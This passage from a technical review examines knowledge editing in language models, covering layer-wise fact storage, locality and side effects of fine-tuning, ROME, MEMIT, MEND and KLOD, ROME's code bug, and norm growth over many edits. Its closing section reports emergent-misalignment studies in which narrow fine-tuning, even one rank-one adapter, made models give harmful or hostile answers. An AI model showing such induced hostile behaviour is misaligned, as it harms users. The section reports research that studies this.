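In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced the states entering the other layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. Over 2,000 facts per model, the set averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a second set that worked, usually larger and deeper in the model.

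They conclude that models store facts across several layers. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a layer that stores none of the information may still be necessary for converting it into a usable form. They also suggest that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at a necessary stage of this processing. In the models they tested, the necessary processing ended on average around layers 5 and 8. Their suggestion would not explain why ROME works as late as layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, unless GPT-J continues processing subjects until much later layers.

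The second sets of layers would also complicate any stricter test of storage. Wang and Veitch argue that the strongest evidence that a fact is stored in a location would be that the location is unique, or at least necessary. If a model has a backup route to the same fact, disabling the main one may leave the answer unchanged. But Hochman and colleagues found these routes only by intervening, and it is unclear whether the models normally use them.

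## Do diffuse updates cause irrelevant text and other side effects?

Zhang and colleagues sorted each method's failed edits on ZsRE into four types: meaningless tokens, missing tokens, text unrelated to the fact, and answers with part of the new answer replaced, often by fragments of the old one. The last type was the most common overall, but for FT-L it was unrelated text, at 47.3% of its errors. They suggest that FT-L's training objective may not suit editing, and add that FT-L changes more of the weights, which leads to more irrelevant text.

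The 47.3% is a share of FT-L's failed edits, so the irrelevant text came in reply to the edited question. The figure doesn't measure whether answers to other questions changed. FT-L's edit success on ZsRE was 53.93%, so if that rate applies to the same cases, roughly a fifth of its answers to edited questions were irrelevant.

Their tests of general ability come closer to measuring a side effect. After five successive edits with FT-L, Llama-2-7b-chat's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 45.39 to 34.60. After five edits with MEND, ROME or MEMIT, it stayed between 45.19 and 45.63. But on the other five benchmarks, FT-L's score either rose or fell by only 0.03 points. With so few edits, the result may also depend on which facts they chose.

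These are correlations across methods that differ in much more than the shape of their updates. For example, FT-L has an unusual loss. Two other methods in the study had side effects without changing the model's weights. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a separate, smaller model. They had the lowest locality scores on ZsRE (23.14% and 30.23%), and SERAC's text was the most repetitive. After an edit changed a statue's material from bronze to limestone, SERAC continued a sentence about the statue by repeating the whole sentence, while FT-L added that the limestone used for the statue was limestone.

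### Diffuse updates with small entries

Two older studies compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. The limit makes an update smaller but doesn't concentrate it in fewer weights.

De Cao and colleagues edited a BART model for question answering and a BERT model for fact-checking, which only has to label a claim true or false. They trained either the first layer or all layers, each with and without a limit. The table gives edit success, the share of other predictions that stayed the same ("kept"), and success on paraphrases. Edit success on fact-checking was 100% in all four cases.

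| Layers trained | Limit | Questions: success | Questions: kept | Questions: paraphrases | Fact-checking: kept | Fact-checking: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | no | 98.68% | 91.43% | 93.59% | 99.44% | 42.24% |
| All | no | 100% | 67.55% | 98.84% | 86.95% | 95.58% |
| First | yes | 81.44% | 92.86% | 78.21% | 99.44% | 40.30% |
| All | yes | 80.65% | 95.56% | 79.38% | 94.07% | 83.30% |

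Without a limit, training all layers changed far more of the other predictions than training one layer did. The all-layer update is also larger in total, because the optimiser moves each additional weight by a similar amount, so the extra changes may come from the update's size rather than its spread across layers. With the limit, the all-layer update left more of the question-answering model's predictions unchanged than either first-layer update did.

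Part of that improvement may come from weaker edits, since about a fifth of them failed. On fact-checking, the limit didn't reduce edit success and still raised the share of predictions kept from 86.95% to 94.07%, though the edits carried over to fewer paraphrases. Training only the first layer kept even more predictions, but most of its edits didn't carry over to paraphrases.

Meng and colleagues found a similar effect on GPT-J, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. Fluency here is the score that falls when text becomes repetitive.

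| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 621.8 |
| FT | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 387.8 |
| FT+L | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 622.8 |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 620.5 |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 620.1 |

FT+L almost matched ROME on locality and slightly beat it on fluency, even though its limit on weight changes pushes most weights in the matrix to change by the same tiny amount. A diffuse update can therefore have local effects. FT+L scored only about half as high as ROME on paraphrase generalisation.

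On GPT-J, FT trains layer 21 and FT+L trains layer 0, so the limit isn't the only difference between them. GPT-J's first MLP processes each token without its context, which might make it harder for an edit there to carry over to new wordings. On GPT-2 XL, where the two methods train neighbouring layers, the contrast is smaller but in the same direction. Locality was 40.4% for FT, 70.3% for FT+L and 75.4% for ROME.

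Fifteen volunteers also compared texts written after 50 edits with ROME and FT+L. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found FT+L's text somewhat more fluent. The fluency result is the opposite of what we would expect if diffuse updates generally made models ramble.

In GPT-2 XL's sample texts for the Pierre Curie edit, the side effects also don't match how diffuse or sparse the updates were. After FT, the model wrote that Curie often collaborated with "his friend Louis Pasteur, a physician", and after ROME it named Joseph Lister. After FT+L, Curie worked on vaccines in one text but discovered radium in another. KnowledgeEditor, whose updates to BART had looked sparse, produced "medicine medicine medicine".

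ROME left Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it should have, but KnowledgeEditor and MEND both changed it to medicine. In another text, Millikan studies the "physical and biological aspects of the human mind". The paper's figure attributes this text to FT, while the paper's discussion attributes it to FT+L. FT seems more likely because its locality is lower. These examples only illustrate the scores, because they are single cases and no one has plotted KnowledgeEditor's updates to GPT-2 XL.

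### FT-L and FT-M

The most useful comparison in the KnowEdit study is between FT-L and FT-M, which train the same layer with different losses. The table shows locality on the four datasets of facts.

| Dataset | FT-L | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | 43.70% | 64.33% | 54.77% | 52.15% | 94.76% |
| ZsRE | 73.42% | 89.78% | 53.67% | 48.32% | 92.79% |
| WikiBio | 79.86% | 93.38% | 62.74% | 61.51% | 69.51% |
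| WikiData counterfact | 50.48% | 76.76% | 51.97% | 46.62% | 94.38% |

FT-M had better locality than FT-L, ROME and MEMIT on all four datasets. Its edit success was at least 99.98% on each, so weaker edits don't explain the difference. Even FT-L had better locality than ROME on two of the datasets, although FT-L's edits often failed, which makes that result harder to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues plotted FT-L's update but not FT-M's, so the claim that FT-M's update is diffuse is an inference from how adaptive optimisers such as Adam work, whichever loss they use. If the inference is right, a diffuse update had fewer side effects than the concentrated updates of ROME and MEMIT. Plotting a heatmap of FT-M's update and measuring its norm would be easy and would make this a much stronger test.

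ROME's locality is lower here than in its own paper partly because the tests differ. The ROME paper tests only facts about other subjects, while the WikiData tests include other facts about the edited subject. Those facts share the subject's key, so ROME is likely to disturb them. FT-M's advantage might be smaller in a test that used only other subjects. ROME also scored slightly higher than FT-M on fluency on all four datasets.

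FT-L's loss would produce odd text when the new answer has several tokens, because it raises the probability of all of them directly after the prompt. If the tokens are "lime" and "stone", their probabilities at that position can't both exceed 50%, and nothing trains the model to write "stone" after "lime". FT-M instead raises the probability of "lime" after the prompt, then of "stone" after "lime".

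In this example, FT-L's average loss per token can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The ROME paper's FT stops training at a loss of 0.03. With a similar threshold, FT-L would keep changing the weights on such an answer until it ran out of steps. Its loss function could therefore cause both the irrelevant text and an unnecessarily large update.

The loss may not explain everything, though. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) found in *KLOD* that only 1.3% of the answers in their CounterFact sample had more than one token. The two losses are the same for one-token answers. Yet when Yang and colleagues edited CounterFact facts one at a time in Llama-3-8B, edit success was 0% for FT-L and 80% for FT-M. They say FT-L also limits how far each weight can move, which might explain some of the difference.

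### Editing facts one at a time or together

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026), Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation comes largely from the training schedule used in editing studies. Researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it, then move on to the next and never return, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole set of facts several times, usually in batches.

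They first kept the batch size at one to isolate the effect of the order. The table shows the results for FT-M on ZsRE. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation.

| Model | Edit success, depth-first | Edit success, breadth-first | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first | Capability, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% | 99.7% | 28.3 | 39.3 | 57.3 |
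| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 100% | 18.1 | 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 99.8% | 25.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 |

Breadth-first training nearly eliminated failed edits. Yang and colleagues found the reason by dividing 1,000 facts into five groups. Under depth-first training, success on the earlier groups fell as the model learned the later ones, while under breadth-first training all five improved together. But the models still lost much of their general ability, and Mistral lost slightly more than it had under depth-first training.

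Larger batches avoided most of this damage. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to steadier gradients, since each step averages over many facts. Larger batches may also help because they need fewer steps. With 3,000 facts and 25 passes, training takes 75,000 steps at a batch size of 1 and 750 at a batch size of 100. Adam's steps are about the same size either way, so the total update could be much smaller with larger batches. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the norms of the updates.

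The final method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, batches and a carefully chosen location. In Llama-3-8B, it trains W₂ in layer 22. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, edit success was 98.97%, and the capability score was 57.04, almost the same as the unedited model's. MEMIT's figures were 26.23% and 25.67. Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF's edit success averaged 33.72 points higher than the best competing method's.

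It also worked at a much larger scale, with nearly perfect edit success up to 100,000 ZsRE edits. The edited models kept their capability, though fewer edits carried over to paraphrases. Models edited with the two competing methods that Yang and colleagues tested at this scale lost capability sharply after 20,000 edits. In Qwen2.5-72B, 1,000 edits succeeded about 99% of the time and lowered the capability score by about one point, from 64.84 to between 63.64 and 63.87, depending on the layer.

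These results show that fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a model. But Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality test with tests of capability, which they consider more direct and rigorous. A model can still do school mathematics and translate German after thousands of its answers to unrelated factual questions have changed, so their results don't show how local the edits were.

### How the loss lets other answers drift

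Jeong and colleagues reran LocFT-BF and measured locality. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, capability was 62.10, compared with 62.11 before, but only 51.24% of the predictions on unrelated prompts were the same. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, only 1.87% were. (Like the KnowEdit test, this one requires the model's top prediction to stay the same, so it is stricter than the ROME paper's.)

In the CounterFact run, capability also fell, from 62.11 to 41.92. This conflicts with the original study, which found almost no loss on the same model and dataset. Jeong and colleagues used the official code and published settings, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

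They argue that much of the damage comes from cross-entropy, the standard fine-tuning loss. For a one-token answer, it is

L = −log P("medicine")

Only the probability of the new answer appears in this formula. If an edit raises it to 0.9, the loss is 0.105, whether the remaining 0.1 is still divided between "physics" and "chemistry" in the old proportions or has all gone to "bananas". The loss also keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training continues to change the weights long after "medicine" has become much more likely than any other answer. Over thousands of edits to the same matrix, these unintended changes can accumulate and affect other prompts.

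KLOD keeps LocFT-BF's schedule and trains the same matrix, but replaces cross-entropy with a loss that has three terms:

L = L_odds + 0.6 · L_nt + 1.2 · L_prefix

- L_odds raises the new answer's probability, p, only until it reaches a threshold of 0.85. It equals log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p)) below the threshold and zero above it.
- L_nt removes the new answer from the model's predictions, rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to 1, and measures their KL divergence from the unedited model's. In the example, it is zero if "physics" and "chemistry" keep their old proportions and large if "bananas" takes over.
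- L_prefix is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the words of the prompt itself.

The table shows what each term contributed after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B.

| Loss | Edit success | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 99.77% | 55.83% | 1.87% | 41.92 |
| L_odds only | 99.72% | 61.73% | 2.02% | 44.24 |
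| L_odds and L_prefix | 99.70% | 52.70% | 9.15% | 60.78 |
| L_odds and L_nt | 99.60% | 52.05% | 41.30% | 60.70 |
| All three (KLOD) | 99.70% | 47.37% | 44.75% | 60.77 |

Stopping at a threshold hardly helped by itself. Most of the gain in locality came from L_nt, which preserves the proportions among the other possible answers. L_prefix alone restored nearly all the lost capability but left locality below 10%, which confirms that capability is a poor proxy for locality. On ZsRE, the two preserving terms contributed about equally and together raised locality from about 51% to 86.47%.

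Weaker edits alone don't seem to explain KLOD's better locality, even though its edits carried over to fewer paraphrases here. When Jeong and colleagues raised the threshold to almost 1, paraphrase generalisation rose to 62.35% and locality fell to 19.48%, but both were still better than with cross-entropy. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD at its usual threshold raised paraphrase generalisation from 55.20% to 68.10% and locality from 8.13% to 29.45%.

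With L_odds only, 98% of the model's predictions on CounterFact's unrelated prompts changed, but in only 19% of cases did the model switch to a token from the new answer. On ZsRE, 49% changed, and fewer than 0.1% switched to such a token. Most of the changed predictions therefore moved to tokens outside the new answer, as we would expect from a loss that doesn't constrain predictions on unrelated prompts.

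KLOD reduces this drift but doesn't stop it. More than half of the CounterFact predictions still changed after 3,000 edits. On ZsRE, locality was around 60% after 150,000 edits, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF.

FT-M's loss gave good locality for single edits in the KnowEdit study, but it doesn't protect against a bad editing schedule either. When Jeong and colleagues used FT-M to edit CounterFact facts one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B, edit success was still 100% after 500 edits, but locality was only 1.5%.

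### Does the spread itself matter?

Jeong and colleagues measured how far the models' outputs had moved, but not the size or shape of the weight changes. LocFT-BF and KLOD both train the same matrix using Adam, with the same learning rate and number of passes, so both updates are probably diffuse. If they are, changing the loss raised locality by 43 points on CounterFact without concentrating the update. KLOD's update might be smaller, since one of its loss terms switches off at the threshold, but that term alone had almost no effect on locality.

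The best evidence that spread does matter comes from the experiments used to choose which weights LocFT-BF trains. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 ZsRE edits to compare five options in every layer: W₁, W₂, the whole MLP, attention and the entire layer. Almost all of the 160 runs on Llama-3-8B achieved near-perfect edit success. Training only W₁ or W₂ preserved capability better than training larger parts of a layer, but training the larger parts generalised better to paraphrases. Training several layers at once did poorly, as did training the whole model.

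Spreading an update over more matrices seems to increase the damage, as it did in BART when the size of the update wasn't limited. But training more weights with the same optimiser also makes the total update larger, and the limited all-layer updates to BART suggest that size explains at least part of the effect. Location also mattered, since capability was generally higher when later layers were trained, even though an update to W₂ in layer 22 should be about as diffuse as one in layer 12. The location finally chosen for Mistral-7B was an entire layer.

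Spreading an update across a single matrix could still do harm if other texts rely on columns that the edited text barely uses, as in the earlier example of an Adam step. None of these comparisons isolates that effect. To test it directly, researchers could train the same matrix on the same facts with Adam and with SGD, use the same loss, stop at the same edit success, and compare locality for updates of equal norm.

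## Do concentrated edits avoid side effects?

Concentrated edits don't reliably avoid side effects. ROME changes one matrix in one layer and mostly leaves facts about other subjects unchanged, but it often damages other facts about the subject it edits. In rare cases a single ROME edit has ruined a whole model, and long series of edits with each of ROME, MEMIT and MEND have done the same.

### Other facts about the same subject

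ROME's formula doesn't protect other facts about the edited subject, because they share the same key. An edit to Pierre Curie's area of work also adds roughly the whole residual to the layer's output when the prompt is about his birthplace. The model then gives the correct birthplace only if later layers can still recover it from the altered output.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINE-KED, a test set for such cases. For example, after an edit changes who the model says is president of the USA, the model should still give the right capital. The questions have three levels of difficulty, depending on how closely they relate to the edited fact (the hard ones are presumably the closest). The table shows scores for Llama-3-8B. The last column is locality on CounterFact, measured with questions about other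 subjects. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that restricts the update to directions that should not affect a sample of other knowledge.

| Method | Same subject, easy | Same subject, hard | Same subject, average | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 49.6% | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| MEND | 71.5% | 54.7% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| ROME | 56.8% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 77.3% |
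| MEMIT | 64.6% | 62.6% | 61.5% | 80.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 78.5% |

Fine-tuning did very poorly on other subjects but preserved more facts about the edited subject than ROME did. This is probably because ROME ties the new answer to the subject, while fine-tuning ties it partly to the rest of the prompt. Fine-tuning would therefore do the most harm to questions that use the same relation as the edit, and CounterFact's questions about other subjects are of this kind ("Robert A. Millikan's area of work is"). Fine-tuning also lost far more on the hard FINE-KED questions than on the easy ones. Which method looks more local therefore depends on which neighbouring facts the test includes.

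The column pattern doesn't explain these differences well either. Zhang and Zhou's own editor, DiKE, learns to split the subject's vector into a part related to the edited fact and a part that should stay the same. For one fact, its update has the form

ΔW = M r qᵀ

where r qᵀ is the kind of update MEMIT makes and M is a matrix that adjusts the output direction. Multiplying by M on the left changes the rows but leaves every column's share of qᵀ as it was. DiKE nevertheless scored 70.6% on average, compared with 61.5% for MEMIT, so the improvement must come from something other than the choice of columns.

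### Which facts cause damage, and which suffer it?

It is hard to know which facts are connected in a real model. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this by training small GPT-2-style models on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. The connections were spread evenly in one set of facts, while in the other a few entities had very many, as in the real world. The models had 6, 12 or 24 layers and learned about 99% of the facts before being edited with ROME.

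After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the same subject. For facts with the same relation but a different subject, the figure was over 99% in every model.

The update had a larger effect on the MLP's output for facts with the same subject than for facts with the same relation, but the difference was sometimes small. In the 24-layer model trained on the uneven facts, the average effect was 5.9 for same-subject facts and 4.7 for same-relation facts. Yet the model kept 17% of the same-subject facts and nearly 100% of the same-relation facts, so the size of the effect is evidently not enough to predict whether an answer will change.

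Editing well-connected subjects did more damage. In the uneven data, the correlation between a subject's number of connections and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in the even data. This may be partly because a well-connected subject has more facts that an edit can damage.

In all six models, facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relation was similar to the edited one. Takahashi and colleagues also report that answers in crowded regions of the model's representation space were more vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker because most of the differences were small and one model showed the opposite. A third factor, "distortion", is the change in the model's final vector for a fact divided by the change in its vector for the subject. Damaged facts had higher distortion, but distortion is close to a measure of the damage itself.

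### When one edit destroys a model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) used ROME to edit each CounterFact fact into a fresh copy of the model. It then measured the edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences and counted the model as collapsed if perplexity exceeded 1,000. This happened for 77 facts in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7b, less than 0.4% of the dataset in each case.

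In the worst case for GPT-J, editing raised perplexity from 50 to 184,391. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero, and scores on two multiple-choice tests fell to about the level of guessing.

Standard editing scores can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, but locality for that edit was perfect and fluency looked normal. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model's general abilities intact. The locality test uses only a few questions per edit, and a few dozen collapses barely change an average over thousands of edits.

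### The cause was in the code

ROME's formula divides the update by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. This number can't be zero or negative for any real key, because C is positive definite. But the published code didn't follow the formula. It used the average key k, computed with random text before the subject, in some places, and the key k₀ of the original prompt in others. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, showed, the code computed

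ΔW = (v − W₂k₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The new denominator can be close to zero if the two keys barely overlap after adjustment with C. The update must then be very large, because the code still forces W₂ to return v for k₀ while moving the weights in a direction that has little effect on the output for k₀.

The example from the discussion of ROME shows that a small difference between keys can make the update much larger. With k = (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0) and the diagonal C, the correct denominator is 3. If the prompt's own key is (2, −0.098, 0, 0), its cosine similarity with k is 0.995, but the denominator falls to 0.02. With the same residual, the update would be 150 times larger.

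A follow-up study, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), measured these quantities in real edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 in normal edits and 0.04 in edits that caused a collapse, while the numerator differed by only a factor of two. The denominator's absolute values depend on how the code scales C⁻¹k, but this scaling cancels out in the update. Going by the averages, the updates that caused a collapse were roughly 500 times larger than normal ones in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and about 70 times larger in Llama-2-7b.

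If the denominator is 240 times too small, every disturbance coefficient also becomes 240 times larger. The typical coefficient of 1/80 estimated for GPT-2 XL would become 3, so the edit would overwhelm the model's processing of text unrelated to the subject.

Nearly all the harmful cases in the two GPT models had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In these models, the first token has an unusual representation, perhaps partly because it can't draw on any other token. The random text moves the subject away from the first position, so the average key is very different from the prompt's own key. Llama 2 avoids this mismatch because it adds a special token at the start of every text. Without that token, it collapses in these cases too. The 21 harmful cases in Llama 2 mostly involve names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and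 remain unexplained.

The fix is to use the average key everywhere. In the cases that had caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, this lowered the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. The original and fixed versions both multiply the residual by the same vector, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so they change the same columns in the same proportions. A heatmap that doesn't show the update's size might look much the same for both.

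But the fixed version doesn't edit these facts well. In the difficult cases, the new answer appeared only 5% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 31% for GPT-J and 19% for Llama 2, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When Yang and colleagues also put random text before the test prompts, success rose to between 91% and 100%. Even then, the edits carried over to at most a third of the paraphrases.

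For ordinary edits, the fix barely reduces edit success. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J and found that the fix lowered edit success by 0.2 points and raised locality from 75.8% to 80.6%.

### What happens after many edits?

Fixing ROME's code removes the sudden collapses, but damage still accumulates. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, edit success was 97.9% with the corrected ROME and 62.4% with the original. With the corrected version, locality was 59.5%, about 21 points lower than when edits were made separately. Random guessing would score 50%.

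In *The Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues also compared four methods over 107 successive edits to Llama-2-7b. The table covers ordinary facts, none of which had caused a collapse. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries.

| Method | Perplexity | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 2,170 | 0.02% | 0% |
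| MEND | 44,600 | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 49.2% | 1.2% |

ROME did best here and fine-tuning did badly, as we would expect if concentrating edits helped. But MEND did worst, even though its updates also looked sparse in the heatmaps. MEND trains its auxiliary network on the original model, and the network may produce poor updates once earlier edits have changed that model. On the 107 difficult facts, all four methods ruined Llama-2-7b.

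ROME did much worse in a more recent test on a reasoning model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with ZsRE facts and then tested it on mathematics. Ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points, and 100 lowered it to almost zero. MEND reduced it to zero after ten edits, while AlphaEdit caused little loss even after 100. The results may differ from those on Llama 2 because solving a mathematics problem takes a long chain of correct tokens, so small disturbances have more chances to make the answer wrong.

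### The edited matrix keeps growing

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, PMET (another locate-and-edit method) and MEND. With all four methods, the norm of the edited matrices grew, and so did the damage to the models' general abilities.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that training, like editing, increases the norms of weight matrices. In Llama-2 7B models, the norms of all the MLP and attention matrices rose after full fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions, after the same training with LoRA (which trains a low-rank update), and after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python. They suggest that this does no harm because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges a few and leaves the rest unchanged. They didn't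 test this explanation separately.

Some growth is to be expected from any series of updates. The norm of the new matrix satisfies

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If an update is unrelated to the existing weights, that term is close to zero and the norm goes up.

But updates in unrelated directions would make the norm grow slowly. A thousand perpendicular updates the size of one ROME edit would raise the norm of the edited matrix in Llama-2 7B from 117 to about 173, far below the 9,291 that Li and Chu measured after 1,000 successive MEMIT edits. MEMIT's updates must have grown much larger during editing, pointed in similar directions, or both.

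*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) attributes the growth to a feedback loop in locate-and-edit methods, and breaks the loop by controlling the norm of the value vector. Such a loop is consistent with the formulas. If earlier edits have enlarged the model's internal vectors, the next value vector may have to be larger too, and storing it enlarges the weights further.

### What does the growth do to the rest of the model?

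Because a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, a layer whose output grows can outweigh the others. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) measured the norms of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. The norms had doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT.

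Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 produced about 1% of the combined norm of all the attention and MLP outputs. Its share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and to almost 40% after MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited accounted for 85%.

The researchers call this "importance hacking" and argue that it makes edits succeed by letting the edited layers override information from elsewhere. That may explain the success of the first few edits, but not success after 10,000. MEMIT's matrices grew the most, yet its edit success in Llama-3-8B was 49.7%, no better than guessing, compared with 72.7% for AlphaEdit. Penalising the size of MEMIT's updates raised its success to 85.7%, which suggests that excessive growth destroys edits as well as general abilities.

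The effects also spread beyond the edited layer. Gupta, Fang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which of two layers a vector in GPT-2 XL came from. The classifiers were almost always right on the unedited model, but after ROME edits to layer 17 they started to fail on vectors from the layers above it, and they did worse as the number of edits grew. After 2,000 edits, the vectors around layer 40 were also only about half as long as before, even though the edits had changed no weights in those layers.

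### Why edits interfere with one another

ROME can store facts without interference if the disturbance coefficients between their keys are all zero. But each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can be mutually perpendicular, even after adjustment with C. If a model stores facts about more than 6,400 subjects, some of their keys must overlap. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

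Hu and colleagues worked out what this overlap does over a series of ROME edits. Let rᵢ be the residual of edit i, and pᵢⱼ its disturbance coefficient for the key of edit j. After n edits, the output for fact j has moved from its intended value by

pⱼ₊₁,ⱼ rⱼ₊₁ + pⱼ₊₂,ⱼ rⱼ₊₂ + … + pₙⱼ rₙ

The sum contains only later edits, so interference is greatest for the first edit and zero for the last. Every edit interferes with facts the model already knew. *EvoEdit* (2025) found a similar pattern in practice. Over 500 edits, made in batches of 50, models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit got much worse at answering questions from earlier batches.

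Hu and colleagues conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their own measurements make linear growth look pessimistic, because the coefficients were centred on zero, so positive and negative disturbances would partly cancel. Suppose the typical coefficient is 1/80 and all residuals have the same size. After 10,000 edits, the accumulated disturbance would be 125 times the residual if every disturbance had the same direction, but only about 1.25 times if their directions were unrelated.

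Even 1.25 times the residual could change many answers, and pairs of facts with high coefficients would interfere much more. The formula also assumes the keys stay fixed, which is realistic for ROME, which edits one layer, but not for MEMIT, which edits several.

Restricting an edit to a few columns wouldn't avoid this overlap. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, an average column was active for at least one input in ten, so changing it could affect a wide range of texts.

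### Small changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues offer a different explanation, which concerns the vectors that come out of the edited layer. They collect these vectors for many texts and find their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. An edit changes the vector by some amount cₖ along direction k. They divide this by the typical size of the original signal in that direction:

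Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

Here n is the number of vectors and σₖ is the singular value for direction k. If Rₖ is above 1, the edit's change to the vector in that direction is larger than the model's normal signal there. The same absolute change is therefore much larger relative to the signal in a weak direction than in a strong one. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 40 million times the smallest.

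The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The model's vectors vary very little in some directions ("dimensional collapse").
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The principal directions stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

If successive edits also push the same way along a weak direction, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues found that the third assumption fails in longer series of edits, because the weak directions shift quickly. They expect this to make the damage worse than the theory predicts, and they describe the theory as a hypothesis that further work could refute.

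This mechanism would matter for ROME and MEMIT because C protects common keys but not particular output directions, so the least-squares step allows the residual to have a component in a weak direction.

It is less clear whether such a component does any harm. A large relative change matters only if later layers use that direction, and Ren and colleagues explicitly don't assume that weak directions are meaningful. Some of the smallest singular values could even be rounding error, because a ratio of 40 million is beyond the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

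Across several points in a series of edits, the correlation between the median Rₖ and locality was −0.91 for ROME, −0.73 for MEMIT and 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The ROME and MEMIT results are consistent with the theory, but Rₖ and the damage would both increase with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. The total norm of the update would probably show a similar correlation.

### A rank-one update that changes general behaviour

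The broadest known effects of small updates come from ordinary gradient training rather than fact editing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough to cause this misalignment, though the 40% figure came from larger adapters.

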